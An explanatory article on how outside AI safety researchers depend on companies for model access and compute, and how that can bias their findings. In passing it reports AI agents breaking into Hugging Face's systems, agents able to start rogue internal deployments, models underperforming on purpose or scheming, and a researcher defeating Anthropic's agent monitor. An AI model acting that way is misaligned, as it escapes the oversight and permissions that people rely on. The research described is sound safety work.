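# How dependence on AI companies for model access and compute can shape outside safety research

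## What do outside AI safety researchers depend on companies for?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, and how people can prevent it. Companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of this work themselves. External researchers, who study a company's models without working for it, do the rest. Most of the leading models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own servers and outsiders send it text through an account. This is called API (application programming interface) access. External researchers therefore need the company's permission to study whether a closed model is dangerous, and often a subsidy from the company as well.

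### Who the external researchers are

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) defines an external researcher as anyone who does not work in-house for a developer and who does research on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission. European Union law uses a narrower definition that requires membership of a university, research institute or similar body, which can exclude people at organisations that also campaign.

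University researchers mostly work through ordinary accounts. They need low prices, and they need a model to stay the same long enough for someone else to repeat the experiment. The second need is hard to meet. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not make it clear enough which version of a model a researcher was querying and which filters were in place.

A small group of specialist organisations tests models for particular dangers. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who oversee it. Transluce, another nonprofit, investigates behaviour such as deception and manipulation. These evaluators want early access to models, in versions the public never sees, and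 answers to their questions from company staff.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, have tested unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites these tests as examples of deeper access than outsiders usually get. Being a government body does not guarantee such access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model itself.

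Independent testers look for flaws in released products, sometimes alone and without asking the company first. Their tests can look exactly like abuse, so they most need accounts that the company won't close because of this. Ideally, they would also have a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules.

### The ladder of access

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model it exposes. With black-box access, they see only the model's outputs. White-box access also lets them see its internal workings, such as its parameters and its activations, the numbers that pass between layers as it processes text. Grey-box access lies in between. Actual arrangements are more finely graded than these labels, and each level lets researchers study questions that they can't study with the level below it.

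The most basic level of access is a public account. It is enough to test whether the public version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released product can hide the model's full capabilities, so a public account is a poor guide to what the model could do without them.

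At the next level of access, the company raises the researcher's usage limits or removes some of the safeguards. Higher limits help researchers test for rare behaviour. To rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model misbehaves as often as once in a thousand answers, a tester needs about 3,000 answers without a single failure, and a low cap on requests can make that impossible. Removing safeguards lets evaluators test whether the model could help someone plan a cyberattack if it did not refuse. For this, they use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests.

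Researchers also depend on companies for a model's raw chain of thought, its unedited written reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers. When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, this reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether it lacked the skill or underperformed on purpose. Charnock and colleagues classify this as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues call it grey-box, so the labels can mean different things in different papers. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever received the raw chain of thought.

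Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples the user chooses. Researchers can use it to test whether a customer could remove a model's safe behaviour or bring out a harmful ability that ordinary prompting never reveals. Many developers sell a version of fine-tuning, but evaluators want an unfiltered version that accepts any training data.

With access to a model's internals, researchers can look for evidence that does not depend on the model's own words. For example, they can check whether the pattern of activations associated with lying appears when the model gives a reassuring answer. They can also intervene in the internal states, which has exposed dangerous abilities that input-output testing missed.

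The remaining levels of access cover what a company has not released. Outsiders with access to pre-release checkpoints, which are versions of a model from before its launch, can test whether the model is able to plan hazardous laboratory work, and the company can still act on the results. OpenAI has supported such tests by outside teams since GPT-4, and those for GPT-5 included laboratory planning, offensive hacking and deception.

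Company staff use some AI models long before they go on sale, and other models never go on sale. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version is too late for some of the worst risks, such as a model tampering with the training of its successor. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether agents used inside AI companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, a question that can be settled only with access to internal-only models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

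The deepest level of access includes training records and staff interviews, which provide evidence about the company as much as about the model. When Anthropic asked METR to review Anthropic's written case about the risk of sabotage by its models, it supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees so that METR could check the argument against material that no test of the model would produce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce's staff will read transcripts of past training and evaluation runs to find out whether OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour capture what its models do. They will work on OpenAI's premises, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment.

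Researchers do not always gain these levels of access in order. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They were investigating how the company's internal agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Although they were on site, they could not query the model involved.

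For closed models the developer both grants access and can end it on every rung. What differs is the form.

| Kind of access | How the developer grants it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | To anyone who accepts the terms of service | The developer suspends or closes the account |
| Higher limits or reduced safeguards | Case by case | The developer restores the ordinary settings |
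| Raw chain of thought | By agreement with chosen evaluators | The agreement lapses, or the developer stops it |
| Fine-tuning | As a paid service; unfiltered only by special permission | The developer withdraws the service or the permission |
| Model internals | Rarely for closed models; to everyone for open-weight models | The developer cuts off a closed model; nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
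| Pre-release checkpoints | By invitation | The developer closes the testing window |
| Internal-only models | By invitation | The developer leaves the exercise, which METR's early-2026 pilot allowed it to do silently |
| Training records and staff interviews | By contract, with further requests at its discretion | The developer declines further requests |

Open-weight models are the exception to this dependence, because anyone can download their parameters. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of its evaluation reports on particular models, going back to 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all dealt with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose Chinese developers had published the weights.

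Companies have legitimate reasons to limit deeper forms of access. An evaluator with bad intentions could use a helpful-only model to carry out the attack they were meant to test for. Detailed output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture to a competitor, and people who assess several companies may carry know-how from one to the next. Supervision also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think these problems are manageable. For example, a developer can let evaluators inspect a model's internals through an interface while keeping the parameters on its own servers, and other industries already use temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. These measures still leave the developer in control of access, and it has serious security reasons to keep that control.

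### Credits, and why testing agents is expensive

A company may permit access that a researcher cannot afford. API customers pay for each token the model reads or writes, a token being a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Testing a model with single questions is cheap, but an agent given a task repeatedly issues a command and reads the result, and at each step it typically rereads the record of everything so far. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, a run of *n* steps involves reading roughly *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the number of steps about quadruples the reading.

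For example, if an agent adds 2,000 tokens at each of 100 steps and the model reprocesses all the earlier text each time, one attempt uses about 10 million tokens. An agent may succeed once and fail the next time, so evaluators repeat each task. Fifty tasks with five attempts each would use about 2.5 billion tokens for one model at one setting. Discounts for text the model has recently processed lower the cost considerably, but long tasks are still far more expensive than short ones.

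Research credits, which give free or discounted use of a company's models or cloud computers, meet some of outside researchers' computing needs. AI developers offer them for safety research, and cloud providers run similar programmes for academics. Credits also matter to well-funded groups. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or gifts from staff at the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens" from those companies for engineering and evaluations. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing. If the free computing stopped, both organisations would have to find a great deal of money or do less.

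Adan and colleagues use this distinction to rate evaluators' independence. They treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, since the provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat credits from a provider as a resource the evaluator only partially controls.

### Soft capture, and the difference between dependence and distortion

Soft capture is influence over researchers that works through dependence and goodwill, without orders, bribes or threats. A researcher who hopes for early access to the next model might choose a question less likely to embarrass the company, or soften the abstract, without anyone at the company asking. The closest established idea is structural capture, a term Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, used in 2021. In Adan and colleagues' summary, researchers who rely on industry infrastructure face implicit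 pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk.

Open coercion is easier to recognise than a researcher's unspoken worry about losing access. If a company tells a researcher to drop a paper or lose an account, the researcher can publish the message. Payment for results also leaves evidence, because the money depends on the verdict. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from accepting payment or any other reward contingent on what they find. That rule would cover an offer of continued access in return for a good report, but not a researcher's suspicion that a bad report would make the next invitation less likely.

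Arthur Andersen, the financial auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues attribute its impaired objectivity partly to internal incentives to keep the client happy. Such incentives can impair objectivity even if the client doesn't buy each favourable opinion. AI safety evaluators who take no fees from companies avoid this financial incentive, but they still value access, and a company can decline to renew it without giving a reason.

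Dependence on a company does not show that any given study is wrong. Anyone can establish dependence from the terms of the arrangement by checking who supplies the model, who pays for the computing, and who can stop the work. Showing that dependence distorted the research, for example by leaving a question unstudied or changing a finding, requires separate evidence. That evidence is hard to collect because there is seldom a comparison case in which the same researcher studies the same model with no access or funding at risk.

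METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of its early-2026 exercise and some of its judgement calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions (the removal of confidential details at a company's request). In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered weakly supported or beside the point. It still stands by its conclusions. This is first-hand testimony that dependence influenced the process, but it gives no reason to think that the finding about rogue deployments was mistaken. METR's decision to disclose the influence also suggests that it was not intent on pleasing the companies.

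Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, so giving up access does not make a researcher's results more accurate. An outsider with only a public account may be independent of the company and still be wrong about its model. Whether the harm from dependence outweighs this gain in accuracy depends on the four ways it could affect research: limits on what outsiders can study, companies' choice of whom to let in, researchers' self-censorship, and company review before publication.

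## How could dependence change research without any threat being made?

Companies' ordinary decisions about whom to invite, what to share and which projects to continue can bias the published evidence about AI safety even if every researcher is honest. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that the companies building the leading models largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

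### Whittaker's argument about infrastructure

The argument that this kind of control distorts knowledge predates most AI safety testing. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. A few large technology firms own those resources, so academics who want to study modern AI need their help. This gives the firms influence over the direction of the field and over the universities that study it. Whittaker concludes that the firms are well placed to shape what people do and don't know about AI.

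She supports this with a parallel from the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished scientists who dissented. She also accuses technology firms of neutralising criticism, partly by funding and promoting their weakest critics. In her view, these critics take the industry's current form as given, while the firms themselves promote technical fixes such as "bias bounties", which reward people for finding discriminatory behaviour in a system.

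Some of what Whittaker describes is open punishment rather than soft capture. The rest of her argument requires only that researchers need something the firms own. The Cold War parallel is evidence that a dominant patron can influence a field's research, but it doesn't show how much AI companies have influenced theirs. Whittaker was also writing mainly about academics and critics of the industry's social effects, not people who test models for dangerous capabilities.

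Whittaker's idea of capture is broader than the one most safety evaluators worry about. On her account, an evaluator could describe a model's dangers honestly and still take for granted that a handful of companies should build it. Kalkar and colleagues raise a related concern about plans for licensed bodies to verify AI systems. These plans concentrate on catastrophic risks from the leading models and pay little attention to everyday uses, such as screening job applicants.

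### Limits on what can be studied

Researchers rarely spend months on a question they have no means of answering. Suppose a team ranks ten questions about a company's models by importance and has enough staff to work on four. Questions 1, 2 and 4 require unreleased models or internal records, so the team works on questions 3, 5, 6 and 7 without asking the company for access. It publishes four sound papers. The next team looks for earlier work to build on and finds work on question 3 but none on question 1.

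Adan and colleagues examined Uhura, a test of language models in African languages designed by the research community Masakhane. Masakhane ran OpenAI and Anthropic models through their public APIs, using free credits from OpenAI, so it could study the models' answers but not their internal workings. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of this black-box access depends on what an evaluation is trying to measure. It may not matter for a test of language ability, but it would matter a great deal for a study of whether a model conceals what it knows.

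Time limits also prevent researchers from studying some questions. None of the five African projects that measured model capabilities documented access to pre-release versions, so their evidence arrived too late to affect the launch decision. Projects that rely on expiring credits have trouble tracking a model through successive updates. Even specialist evaluators with early access seldom get more than a few weeks, and often get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. These short periods rule out a three-month study, whatever kind of access the company grants.

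Security and the cost of supervision may justify all of these limits, but the limits still leave some questions unstudied.

This kind of influence should affect which topics researchers publish on. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) developed a way to look for such an effect in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They grouped papers into topics by the overlap in the works they cited, then compared the share of papers with industry ties in each topic. If ties were unrelated to subject matter, the shares should be roughly equal. The same comparison could show whether safety researchers with company access cluster around certain questions.

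Evidence that company-supported researchers cluster on certain topics would not establish why they do, since companies may support people who already work on those topics. It also would not reveal a question that everyone has abandoned. To detect that, researchers would have to publish their ranked lists of questions before they knew what access they would get.

### Choice of who is let in

A company can also change the overall published results by choosing among honest evaluators who use different methods. One evaluator might count any partial answer to a dangerous request as a problem, while another counts only complete and usable instructions. Suppose nine evaluators test comparable models, and the most lenient reports problems in 10 per cent of tests, the next in 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. The average is 50 per cent. If the company invites only the three most lenient, the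 average of the published results falls to 20 per cent, even though no evaluator has changed its findings.

The company can end up with mild evaluators without seeking them. Suppose it invites all nine at first and, after each round, declines to renew whichever one caused the most friction. If that is always the harshest, the average falls from 50 per cent to 45 after one round, 40 after two and 20 after six. Each decision could look like a reasonable preference for people who are easy to work with.

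Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual. Philosophers of science call this process industrial selection. Their argument requires that scientists use a variety of methods and that the field reward merit. Industry money then helps some scientists produce more, and the field promotes them for it.

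*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how pharmaceutical companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to find drugs for irregular heartbeats safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent in their field. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds that the favoured scientists need not use bad or unreliable methods. Companies can also amplify the effect by selectively publicising favourable results.

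Selection does not always produce bias. Companies have to check that evaluators are competent and can keep secrets, and they can supervise only a few at a time. If these criteria are unrelated to harshness, the expected average for three evaluators chosen this way in the illustration remains 50 per cent, although the average for a particular three could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent by chance. Selection produces bias when a company's criteria are linked to the results, as a preference for smooth working relationships plausibly is.

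An outsider could look for that link by giving invited and uninvited evaluators the same public model and comparing their results. Nine evaluators can form 84 groups of three, so a random choice would pick the three with the mildest results only about once in 84 times. But the outsider would need to know who was invited. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's reports frequently mention outside testing without naming the testers. A short list of familiar names would not be good evidence of the link either, because the field of specialist evaluators probably employs only a few hundred people.

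### Self-censorship

An evaluator who has gained access then has something to lose. A simple model captures the decision. Let *V* be the value to the researcher of publishing a finding, including its benefit to the public and to the researcher's career. Let *p* be the chance, as the researcher sees it, that publication will cost them their access, and let *L* be the value of that future access. A researcher who weighs these as an expected cost publishes only if

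*V* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose publishing a finding is worth 1.5 units to a researcher, who thinks doing so has a 5 per cent chance of ending their access. If future access is worth 40 units, the expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the researcher withholds the finding, even though the company has never cut anyone off. If future access is worth only 5 units, the expected loss is 0.25 and the researcher publishes.

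The 40 could apply to an evaluator who sees models before release, and the 5 to an academic with an ordinary account. In this model, the people with the best view of a company's systems are under the most pressure to keep quiet about them.

A researcher can also soften a finding instead of withholding it. Suppose a more cautious version is worth 1.2 to the researcher and carries only a 2 per cent chance of losing access, for an expected loss of 0.8. Publishing it leaves a net gain of 0.4, while publishing the blunt version would leave a net loss of 0.5, so the researcher softens the paper. Brundage and colleagues warn of this pressure on assessors, whose access to future models depends on cooperative relationships with developers. METR has said that such relationships affected some of its judgement calls, which is a mild form of the same pressure.

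Whether self-censorship would suppress the most important findings depends on how fast the perceived risk grows with the severity of the finding, and nobody has measured that for AI evaluators. At a constant risk of 5 per cent, the expected loss from publishing is 2, so a finding worth 10 is published and only modest findings are withheld. But a researcher may expect a company to react more strongly to a more damaging paper. If the perceived risk rises to 30 per cent, the expected loss is 12 and even the major finding is withheld.

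Because *p* is the researcher's own estimate, a company can raise it unintentionally, for example by closing one account without explanation. A credible promise not to punish critical work might lower *p* to 1 per cent, which would reduce the expected cost in the first illustration to 0.4. Companies that want frank criticism therefore have a reason to say in advance how they decide whether to renew access.

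Self-censorship is the hardest of the four channels to detect because people decide privately to hold back. Anonymous surveys are one way to look for it. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let certain Boeing employees certify parts on its behalf. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39 per cent of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. As company employees, they were more exposed than external researchers, but the surveys revealed a fear that would not have appeared in the certificates they signed.

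Researchers could compare the analyses they planned with those they published, or look at whether people write more critically after their access ends. Neither comparison would be conclusive, since most unpublished results are probably just weak and former insiders may become more critical because they have learned more.

### Review and silent withdrawal

A finding that a researcher wants to publish may not appear, because the researcher's agreement with the company may let the company review the text first or withdraw from the assessment without public notice. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, four of them unfavourable. If two of the unfavourable ones are not published, the public sees two bad results out of eight, or 25 per cent, instead of 40 per cent, even though everything published is accurate. If withdrawals were unrelated to the results, the expected share would stay at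 40 per cent, so which assessments are missing matters more than how many.

Private testing can have a similar effect even when no outside researcher writes a report. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues showing that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, so its scores contain some random error. Suppose, as an illustration, that all 27 variants were equally good and a company published only the highest score. On average, that score would be about two standard deviations of the random error above the models' true level. Readers who saw only that score could not correct for this bias.

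Companies can have good reasons to review a report, such as keeping a security weakness out of it. Outsiders can't tell justified deletions from self-serving ones by reading the published report, but they could by comparing it with the draft. A count of assessments started would show how many were never published.

Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so outsiders rarely see the terms on scope and publication. Medicine responded to a comparable problem with drug trials by creating public registries. A registry of AI assessments, with each one entered before testing begins, would let readers see, for example, that ten assessments had started but results had been reported for only eight.

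### What pushes the other way

External researchers also have reasons to publish bad news, because a harsh finding can build an evaluator's reputation. METR's *Why donate?* appeals to potential donors partly by citing results that AI companies may not have welcomed, including a randomised trial in which experienced software developers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them, and a report on the risk of rogue agents inside four AI companies. In the model of self-censorship, such rewards raise *V*. If publishing the withheld finding were worth 2.5 instead of 1.5, it would exceed the expected loss of 2 and the researcher would release it. But an evaluator whose donors worry about AI may also gain from making a danger sound worse than it is.

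Competition between developers means that a researcher loses less if any one of them withdraws access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If access to other companies could replace 30 of the 40 units in the illustration, the loss would be 10, the expected loss would be 0.5, and the researcher would publish. This protection is weaker for questions about one company, because studying a rival's model can't answer them. It also fails if other companies read the same critical paper and decide that its author is difficult to work with.

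Some companies want outsiders to find their faults. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues count this kind of discovery among the main benefits of letting evaluators work inside a company, since the company can fix a weakness before it causes an incident. A company may also want a favourable verdict that outsiders will believe, which it can get only from an evaluator who is free to reach an unfavourable one. But a company that wants to know about its faults may not want the public to know, so its interest in finding them protects the search for problems better than it protects publication.

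Philanthropic funding removes a company's power over salaries. Elizabeth Barnes of METR once wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples were its free access to models and its willingness to take donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as these made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR has since stopped taking such donations, but it still needs the companies for access.

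Independent money can also reinforce the choices companies have already made. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding, without additional restrictions, can make industrial selection worse. Suppose, for example, that the three mildest of the nine evaluators have had early access for several years and have published more than the other six as a result. If a foundation with no ties to industry then awards grants based on past publications, it funds the same three, and the average rate of reported problems stays at 20 per cent.

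## What follows when a company can close a researcher's account?

Most external researchers study closed models through an ordinary account, under a contract that lets the company close it. A closure can stop an experiment halfway and cut the researcher off from the model for every other project. It may also lead colleagues who hear about it to choose topics less likely to get their own accounts closed. The risk to researchers depends on the contract's wording and how the company applies it.

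### What the contracts forbid

The standard contracts forbid much of what safety testers do. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual accounts in most of the world, bar users from bypassing safety mitigations, extracting output automatically, trying to discover the models' inner workings, or using output to develop competing models. Testers usually check a model's safeguards by attempting a jailbreak, a request worded to get an answer the safeguards should block. This breaks the rule on safety mitigations even if the tester reports the result to OpenAI the same day.

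Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so a researcher can ask for permission. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy also bars banned users from returning through another account and bars anyone else from giving them access. A banned researcher therefore can't finish a study on a colleague's account without putting that account at risk.

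Both companies also prohibit customers from using their models to build competing ones. They have commercial and safety reasons for this, since a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But these rules can also restrict research. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) list training any machine-learning model as an example of forbidden competition. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on a dispute described below, criticises this wording as broad enough to restrict any AI research. A researcher who trains a small model on answers from Claude, Anthropic's model, to find out whether a bad habit passes from one to the other needs Anthropic's authorisation, even though the small model competes with nothing. Anthropic's contract for API customers, which ConductAtlas quotes, has a narrower ban that covers only competing products and models,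 but the Usage Policy also applies to these customers.

The companies decide whether someone has broken the rules. OpenAI can close an individual account if it determines that the person's use could cause risk or harm to the company, its users or anyone else. Anthropic can do so without notice if it believes the user has breached its terms. Those terms prohibit conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes could cause it "reputational harms". The clause is presumably meant for customers who use Claude for something disgraceful, but its wording does not exclude a paper showing that Claude gives dangerous advice, which would also harm Anthropic's reputation.

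API customers, who include most researchers running large experiments, have firmer protection on paper. OpenAI's May 2025 contract for them commits it to reasonable efforts to warn a customer before a suspension and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. OpenAI must also give written notice and thirty days to fix a breach before it can end the contract over it. However, it can suspend access without warning where reasonably necessary. The contract also bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Read literally, that could stop a suspended customer from describing the dispute publicly. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's API contract excludes liability for any losses from a suspension.

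| Contract | Grounds for suspension or closure | Notice | Appeal or restoration | Exemption for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual accounts (January 2026) | Breach, legal duty, or use that could cause risk or harm | None promised for a breach | Appeal through customer support | None in the terms |
| OpenAI, API and business customers (May 2025) | Breach, legal duty or a security emergency | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions | Access restored once the problem is resolved | None for bypassing safeguards |
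| Anthropic, individual accounts (October 2025) | Belief that the user has breached the terms, or legal duty | None required | Appeal through the support centre | Only by prior authorisation, under the Usage Policy |

Google handles exemptions differently. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids users to circumvent safety filters but allows Google to make exceptions for scientific or educational work. Researchers could cite this provision when contesting a suspension, but it does not assure them in advance that their work will be exempt.

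A company may also announce an exemption that does not appear in the rule. Anthropic's November 2026 policy prohibits sustained and needless cruelty toward its models, and a long hostile conversation designed to test a model could look like a violation. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had said the ban does not apply to research. To rely on that exemption, a researcher would have to know about the statement and trust the enforcement staff to follow it.

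### Why honest testing looks like abuse

Companies can't have staff read every conversation, so they rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag suspicious requests and answers. A classifier's decisions are based only on the text and the pattern of use. Someone checking whether a model refuses to explain how to poison a water supply sends the same words as someone who wants to poison one.

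A safety tester's account may look worse than a criminal's. To learn how often a safeguard fails, a researcher has to try many versions of the same harmful request and repeat each one. If a company suspends any account after 20 flagged requests, a tester who sends 3,000 will lose access almost immediately, while a criminal who sends five will not. Raising the limit to 5,000 would spare the tester but let a determined criminal try thousands of times.

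Changing the threshold for closing accounts won't let a company distinguish safety researchers from people trying to misuse its model, because their prompts can look the same and don't reveal their purpose. To tell them apart, the company needs other information, such as who the researcher is, what they registered in advance, or whether they later reported what they found. Proposals to protect researchers are largely about who should collect that information and when.

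### Closures and warnings

The best-documented closures involve Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested whether the generator would reproduce copyrighted images and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. Suspended testers don't get refunds and can lose hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account is also difficult because Midjourney blocks their credit card and email address.

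Southen co-wrote the 2024 paper, so this is a first-hand account from someone with a grievance. He and Marcus still published their findings in January 2024, so the suspensions made the research more expensive but did not stop it. If another tester gave up after the same treatment, no article would record it.

Midjourney had also revised its terms to warn users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property, at a cost to the company, that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues interpret this as a deterrent to research on copied images. Because of the cost condition, it is uncertain whether the warning would apply to a tester, but a tester without a lawyer might not want to take the risk.

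In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid the raw chain of thought from users. It emailed some people who tried to get the model to reveal this reasoning, accusing them of trying to circumvent safeguards and warning that they could lose access to the model. Ars Technica reported that one recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, which pay people for reporting flaws. Figueroa complained that the warning got in the way of his safety testing.

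OpenAI said it hid the model's reasoning partly so that it could monitor the unedited thoughts for signs of manipulation. That meant not training the thoughts to be presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users text that it had not made presentable. It also cited competitive advantage. The safety reason is serious, but hiding the reasoning prevented outsiders from checking evidence that OpenAI considered useful for its own monitoring. The reports describe warnings, not widespread account closures. They show that OpenAI enforced the rule against at least one good-faith tester, but not that it ended anyone's research.

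Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI in 2025 shows that a company can separate safety testing from other uses. In August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access for breaking its terms. It said OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models, including on coding and on responses to prompts about topics such as self-harm. OpenAI replied that evaluating rivals' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and later that month the two companies published results of safety tests on each other's models.

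OpenAI is a competitor with lawyers, a public platform and a model that Anthropic also wanted to test, none of which a doctoral student has. Anthropic made the exception for OpenAI through a spokesperson, after the closure, and its standard terms still contain no general permission for safety evaluations.

### What the 2024 comparison found

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main AI system, they recorded what access outsiders had, whether the company had a researcher programme or a bug bounty, and whether it offered a legal safe harbour. They also checked whether the company disclosed how it enforced its rules, explained its decisions to users and let them appeal.

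A comparison of AI companies found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. It found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. They did not protect someone who got a chatbot to produce hate speech or misinformation in order to show that it could. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith.

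Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot calculate how often suspensions happened or check whether the companies had other reasons for them. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, which suggests that many testers broke the rules without consequences.

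The paper offers more direct evidence of how people reacted to the risk, summarising informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They described waiting for someone else to try a kind of test before attempting it themselves. Some researchers chose milder subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images, and some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. The research concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which people could download and test without an account that could be closed.

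This looks like both self-censorship and limits on what can be studied. But the sample consisted of people who had chosen to do safety research, some of whom had been suspended themselves. It left out anyone the risk had deterred altogether, and it might have overrepresented people with complaints. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is imperfect. It shows that some researchers changed their behaviour, but not how many did.

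More than 350 people signed an open letter, published with the paper, that called on AI companies to protect good-faith researchers. Some gaps have since narrowed. For example, Anthropic's 2025 terms direct suspended users to an appeals process, which the comparison did not find in 2024.

### When the account stays open but the model changes

By 2026 companies could also limit a researcher's work by leaving the account open and weakening the answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with attempts at distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Users were notified each time.

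Anthropic disclosed another restriction in Fable's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. If a request was about developing the most advanced language models, the company would make Fable less effective without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

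Safety researchers had trouble telling whether the restriction applied to them because much of their work, such as studying a model's internals or training it to behave safely, uses the same methods and software as building a better model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* recounts conversations with friends in the field, almost none of whom could tell whether their research would trigger the hidden limits. They were very reluctant to use Fable as a result. The conversations show how a restriction on a tiny share of requests can affect a much larger group if nobody knows which requests it covers, though they took place within a day of the launch and don't show a lasting effect.

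Secretly weakening a model also makes tests of it less reliable. Critics worried that this would prevent academics from benchmarking Fable, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. If Fable did badly on a task, a tester would not know whether it lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened it.

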